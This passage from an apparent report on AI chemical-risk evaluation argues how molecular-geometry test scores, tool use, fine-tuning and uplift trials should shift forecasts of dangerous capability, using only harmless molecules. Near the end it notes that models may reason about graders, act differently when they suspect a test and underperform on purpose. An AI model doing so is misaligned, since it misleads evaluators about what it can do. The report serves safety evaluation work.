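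Its 16 recommendations include continued monitoring of AI, a list of warning signs of misuse, and closer contact with companies that sell AI tools for chemistry. The group also discusses measures those companies could take, such as verifying users, screening requests and running "red-flag" evaluations before release to detect dangerous capabilities. It notes that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI but could contribute to certification standards. The report also recommends that the OPCW use AI in its own work, such as to process declarations from member states and train inspectors.

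The group examined AI as a changing collection of models, software and automated equipment. From this perspective, it matters little whether the geometry in an answer comes from a language model's activations or from a program the model runs.

### From poor geometry to low risk

A forecaster could reasonably argue that a model that does badly on tests of molecular shape poses little chemical risk. Shape affects how molecules behave, so such a model will make mistakes wherever shape matters. Someone with little training is unlikely to notice them, and mistakes accumulate over a long piece of work. If a task has ten steps, the model gets each right 80% of the time, and nobody corrects the errors, all ten will be right only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time.

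The argument assumes that the model works alone. With standard chemistry software, GPT-6 Astra built 85% of the molecules in MolDraft correctly, regardless of what geometry its activations contain. Fine-tuning can also change the result with few resources. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, learned to write good conformers through small corrections to its weights. A low score for an unmodified model is therefore weak evidence about what someone else could get it to do, especially if the weights are public.

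Scores also go out of date quickly. In early 2025, language models ranked conformers with close to chance accuracy, and by September 2026 the best model ordered about five in six pairs correctly. A forecast for the next two years should depend more on this trend than on the latest score.

The most serious weakness of using spatial ability to forecast dangerous capabilities is that much useful help with chemistry doesn't involve geometry. Explaining a paper or finding the fault in a failed teaching experiment may require knowledge and judgement but no coordinates. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern known threats, so neither definition requires a model to predict the shape of an unfamiliar molecule, and a model with poor spatial abilities could reach either level.

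Tests can also wrongly suggest that a model's grasp of geometry is poor. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores non-linearly, and a wrong R/S label may come from misreading a ring digit. The inference from poor geometry to low risk is strongest when the model still fails with software, fine-tuning and ample time to reason, and when the tasks it fails are ones where a correct answer depends on shape. Even then, the inference applies only to those tasks.

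### From good geometry to high risk

A model that handles molecular shape well might seem dangerous because it has overcome one obstacle to advanced chemistry and may have other abilities too. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the best models at ranking conformers, are also strong general-purpose models. Weighing several small physical effects from a list of coordinates is hard, so a model that can do it is probably competent at many easier tasks. On this view, skill with geometry is useful to a forecaster mainly as a sign of general ability.

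Other software already provides accurate molecular geometry. MMFF94, which dates from 1996, ranks conformers much better than any of the language models that Semakin and colleagues tested. If accurate geometry alone created a high risk, that risk would have existed for decades. A language model could still increase the risk by making existing tools easier to use, but researchers would need to measure that effect in people who use the model, because a conformer-ranking score doesn't capture it.

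Someone with a correct molecular structure also faces material, practical and legal barriers to causing harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention and national laws restrict what people can make and acquire, and laboratory work requires skills that written instructions convey only in part. These barriers can weaken. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier but not an absolute one. The barriers also protect less against states. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive programmes, which capable models could accelerate.

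Benchmarks also differ from real assistance because their questions include the necessary information and have known answers. In practice, a user may ask the wrong question, describe a problem inaccurately or fail to carry out correct advice. Developers' safeguards may also block the request. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which left many users with access to much less than the model could do.

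The two sides of the argument can both be partly right. Suppose a project succeeds only if it overcomes two independent obstacles, one analytical and one practical. If a model raises the chance of overcoming the analytical obstacle from 60% to 90%, and the chance of overcoming the practical one stays at 2%, the overall chance of success rises from 1.2% to 1.8%. That is a relative increase of 50% and an absolute increase of 0.6 percentage points. Whether the increase is acceptable depends on how many people might try and how severe the harm would be, neither of which a geometry score measures.

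### How far a result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to express how much evidence a test provides. If O is the odds that a model has a dangerous capability, a test result changes them to

O′ = O × P(result | capable) / P(result | not capable).

Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 20% chance of having a dangerous chemistry capability, which is odds of 0.25. The model then does badly on an unaided geometry test. The forecaster expects this result from 70% of models without the capability, but also from 50% of models with it, because those may rely on software or other kinds of knowledge. The new odds are 0.25 × 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.18, so the forecast falls only to about 15%.

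Suppose that a large trial finds no benefit from giving people the model. If 10% of capable models and 80% of the others would produce this result, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.1/0.8 ≈ 0.03 and the forecast to about 3%. These probabilities are illustrative, but the example shows why a forecaster should ask how often a dangerous model would produce the same result. Several geometry tests on one model share many causes of error, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as if the tests were independent would exaggerate the evidence.

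The table gives the direction and rough size of the change that different findings would justify.

| Finding | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|
| An unaided model handles geometry badly | Slightly lower, for that model |
| It still fails with tools, fine-tuning and ample time | Lower for tasks that depend on shape |
| An unaided model handles geometry well | Slightly higher, mainly as a sign of general ability |
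| Novices do much better on realistic benign tasks with the model than without it | Much higher |
| A large, well-run trial finds almost no difference | Much lower |
| Practical or legal barriers weaken | Higher, even if the model hasn't changed |

### Matched enantiomers and rewritten strings

Researchers can build all the geometry tests from harmless molecules, such as amino acids, flavour compounds and simple hydrocarbons. They can then publish the tests, and other laboratories can repeat them without handling dangerous information.

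Asking about both enantiomers of a molecule distinguishes a model that uses handedness from one that ignores it or overreacts to any change in the text. The four-string set for carvone does this for R/S labels. A version for properties would ask about some that enantiomers share and some that differ. For example, the two forms of carvone have the same boiling point but rotate polarised light by the same amount in opposite directions. A model that ignores the chiral token will give the same direction for both, and one that treats the strings as unrelated compounds may give different boiling points. The test doesn't require measured values, because it only checks whether the boiling points match and the rotations are equal and opposite.

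A tester can separate a model's response to a molecule from its response to the text by asking for the same property from five valid spellings of each molecule, including some that need the opposite chiral token. If the answers vary as much across spellings of one molecule as across different molecules, the model is mostly responding to the notation. A model that gives every molecule the same answer will be perfectly consistent, so researchers should report accuracy too.

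A system with RDKit can convert every spelling of a molecule to the same canonical string before the language model does anything else. Consistent answers across spellings are then evidence about the system, and show little about how the language model represents molecules.

### Bond-graph baselines and misleading cases

A simple predictor that uses only the bond graph shows how much of a score requires no knowledge of shape. The comparison should use the error that remains after the baseline, because a high baseline can hide an improvement. If E is the average squared error, the model's skill relative to the baseline is

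S = 1 − E(model) / E(baseline).

Suppose the baseline explains 96% of the variance in average interatomic distances across a set of molecules, and the model explains 97%. The one-point gain removes a quarter of the baseline's remaining error, so the model's skill is S = 1 − 0.03/0.04 = 0.25. A model that explained only 96% would have zero skill. Researchers should fit the baseline and the model's probe on the same training molecules and test both on new ones.

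Testing a model on cases where common rules fail shows whether it weighs physical effects or follows a shortcut. The tester has to choose the rule before seeing the model's answers, because selecting cases that the model got wrong would guarantee a poor score. Each test set should include cases where the rule works and cases where it fails, with the two groups weighted equally. On the conformer pairs with different numbers of hydrogen bonds, equal weighting would lower the hydrogen-bond rule's score from 89% to 50%.

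Long hydrocarbons are another example, because the rule that chains stretch out fails once a hairpin becomes more stable. Running a good force field on the same questions would confirm that a method using shape can answer the exceptions correctly.

### Rotated and reflected coordinates

When a prompt contains coordinates, rotating the molecule tests whether the model recognizes its shape or only the particular numbers. Reflecting the molecule is a useful second test because it changes handedness but not energy.

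Both edits can be made by changing signs in a list of x, y and z coordinates. For L-alanine, reversing the sign of every x and y value rotates the molecule by 180° about the z-axis, so it remains L-alanine. Reversing the sign of only the z values, or of all three sets, produces its mirror image, D-alanine.

| Signs reversed | Molecule | R/S label | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L-alanine | S | Unchanged |
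| x and y | L-alanine | S | Unchanged |
| z | D-alanine | R | Unchanged |
| x, y and z | D-alanine | R | Unchanged |

A model that relies on how much the text has changed will do badly, because reversing the signs in two coordinate columns changes more text than reversing them in one, but only the single reversal changes the molecule. Rotating the molecule by arbitrary angles would make the test harder, since every number would change. Shuffling the list of atoms would remove another familiar pattern.

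### Unpublished structures

Testing a model on new structures helps to separate reasoning from recall. Researchers could design harmless molecules with unfamiliar frameworks, calculate their conformers and keep the results private until after the test. Changing one group on a well-known molecule isn't enough, because a model may recall the original and adjust its answer slightly.

New molecules may also be harder than published ones, so a lower score on them doesn't necessarily mean the model was recalling published answers. The molecules in the two sets should have similar sizes, rings and numbers of rotatable bonds, and the tester should also run a method that can't recall answers, such as a force field, on both sets. Suppose a language model scores 80% on published structures and 60% on new ones, while a force field scores 90% and 85%. The force field's drop suggests that about 5 of the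 language model's 20 lost points come from difficulty. Recall could explain much of the other 15.

When researchers test a closed model through its developer's service, they lose control of the questions, so they should keep a separate, unused set for testing later models.

### Accepting any valid conformer

A flexible molecule has several correct shapes, so a test that compares a model's answer with just one of them can mistake a different conformer for an error. For example, if the reference for butane is the stretched form and the score is the root-mean-square error over the six distances between carbons, a different correct conformer will still receive a nonzero error.

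- A perfect gauche conformer differs in one distance, from 3.90 to 3.03 Å. Its error is √(0.87²/6) ≈ 0.36 Å.
- A stretched form with one end bond 0.3 Å too long has three wrong distances. They are too long by about 0.30, 0.25 and 0.28 Å, which gives an error of only 0.20 Å.

The score is better for a molecule with a bond 20% too long than for a correct conformer. It is better to check the atoms, bonds and configuration separately, as MolDraft does, and then accept any conformer that passes. To test geometry closely, the grader should also relax the submitted structure to the nearest energy minimum and record how much energy it loses. A large loss indicates strain even if the bonds are correct. The grader must check the structure before relaxing it, because relaxation could repair errors.

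To test whether the model has learned the range of shapes that a molecule takes, researchers should ask it for many conformers and compare their frequencies with a calculated distribution. A test that accepts any single conformer would give full marks to a model that always writes butane in its stretched form.

### Runs with and without tools or fine-tuning

Separate runs show whether an ability comes from the original model, from additional training or from software. The most complete comparison includes four versions of the language model and one control without a language model.

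| Version tested | What a good score would establish |
|---|---|
| Original model without tools | Ordinary training and written reasoning are enough |
| Original model with tools | The combined system can do the task |
| Fine-tuned model without tools | The model can learn the task from examples |
| Fine-tuned model with tools | A user with training data and software could do it |
| A fixed script that runs the software | The task doesn't require a language model |

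Researchers can avoid crediting the language model with the software's work by comparing it with a script that runs the same tools without the model. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of cases alone and 80% with tools, while the script succeeds in 70%. The tools raise the model's score by 60 percentage points, but the model adds only 10 points to the script's score.

Researchers should state a limit on time, cost and written reasoning for every version they test. Testing with only one small budget could badly underestimate a model's ability, since accuracy rose with spending in the conformer study. Researchers should train fine-tuned versions on molecules that are not in the test, and report how many examples they used. Even if two models reach the same score, more people could probably obtain the ability if it takes 100 examples than if it takes a million.

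Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because safeguards can block harmless questions about chemistry or biology, and scoring those refusals as errors makes a restriction look like a lack of ability. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how graders will score them, and warns that the company's alignment tests don't establish reliability in every setting. A low capability score calls for similar caution, because the model might have performed below its ability.

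### Explaining a model and making a safety decision

Tests meant to explain how a model gets its answers are designed to rule out shortcuts. A model that gets an answer by counting bonds, recalling a textbook or running RDKit doesn't need an internal representation of shape to do so. Probes, bond-graph baselines, rewritten strings and runs without tools suit this purpose.

For a safety decision, all those ways of getting the answer count, because correct help benefits the user whether the model calculated a torsion angle internally or used a program. Testers should give the model the tools, training and time that a realistic user could provide, and compare the result with what that user could do without the model. Subtracting a bond-graph baseline at this stage would be a mistake, because it would leave out help that the user receives.

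A controlled trial measures that help most directly. Researchers could randomly assign people with basic training to complete a harmless task from a teaching laboratory, either with the model or with ordinary reference material and software. If p is the success rate in each group, the uplift is

U = p(with model) − p(without model).

In a trial with 50 people in each group and success rates of 35% and 20%, the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 32 points, so the result is consistent with both no benefit and a large one. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 6 to 24 points. A small trial that finds no statistically significant uplift is therefore poor evidence of safety.

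Even a large trial with benign tasks needs careful interpretation, because the tasks may require different skills from harmful work and the participants may be less persistent than someone with a strong motive. Developers can partly address these differences by running restricted tests with qualified experts and keeping the questions unpublished. They also have to assess safeguards and practical barriers separately, since the trial measures only what the model adds.

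Geometry tests can still serve as a quick early warning. A developer could run the same tests on every new model and look for sudden improvements, particularly on unfamiliar molecules and cases where simple rules fail. Google's alert thresholds already allow several kinds of evidence to prompt a closer assessment. If a geometry score rose sharply, the developer could run the slower trials sooner, but a low score shouldn't be a reason to skip them or relax safeguards.
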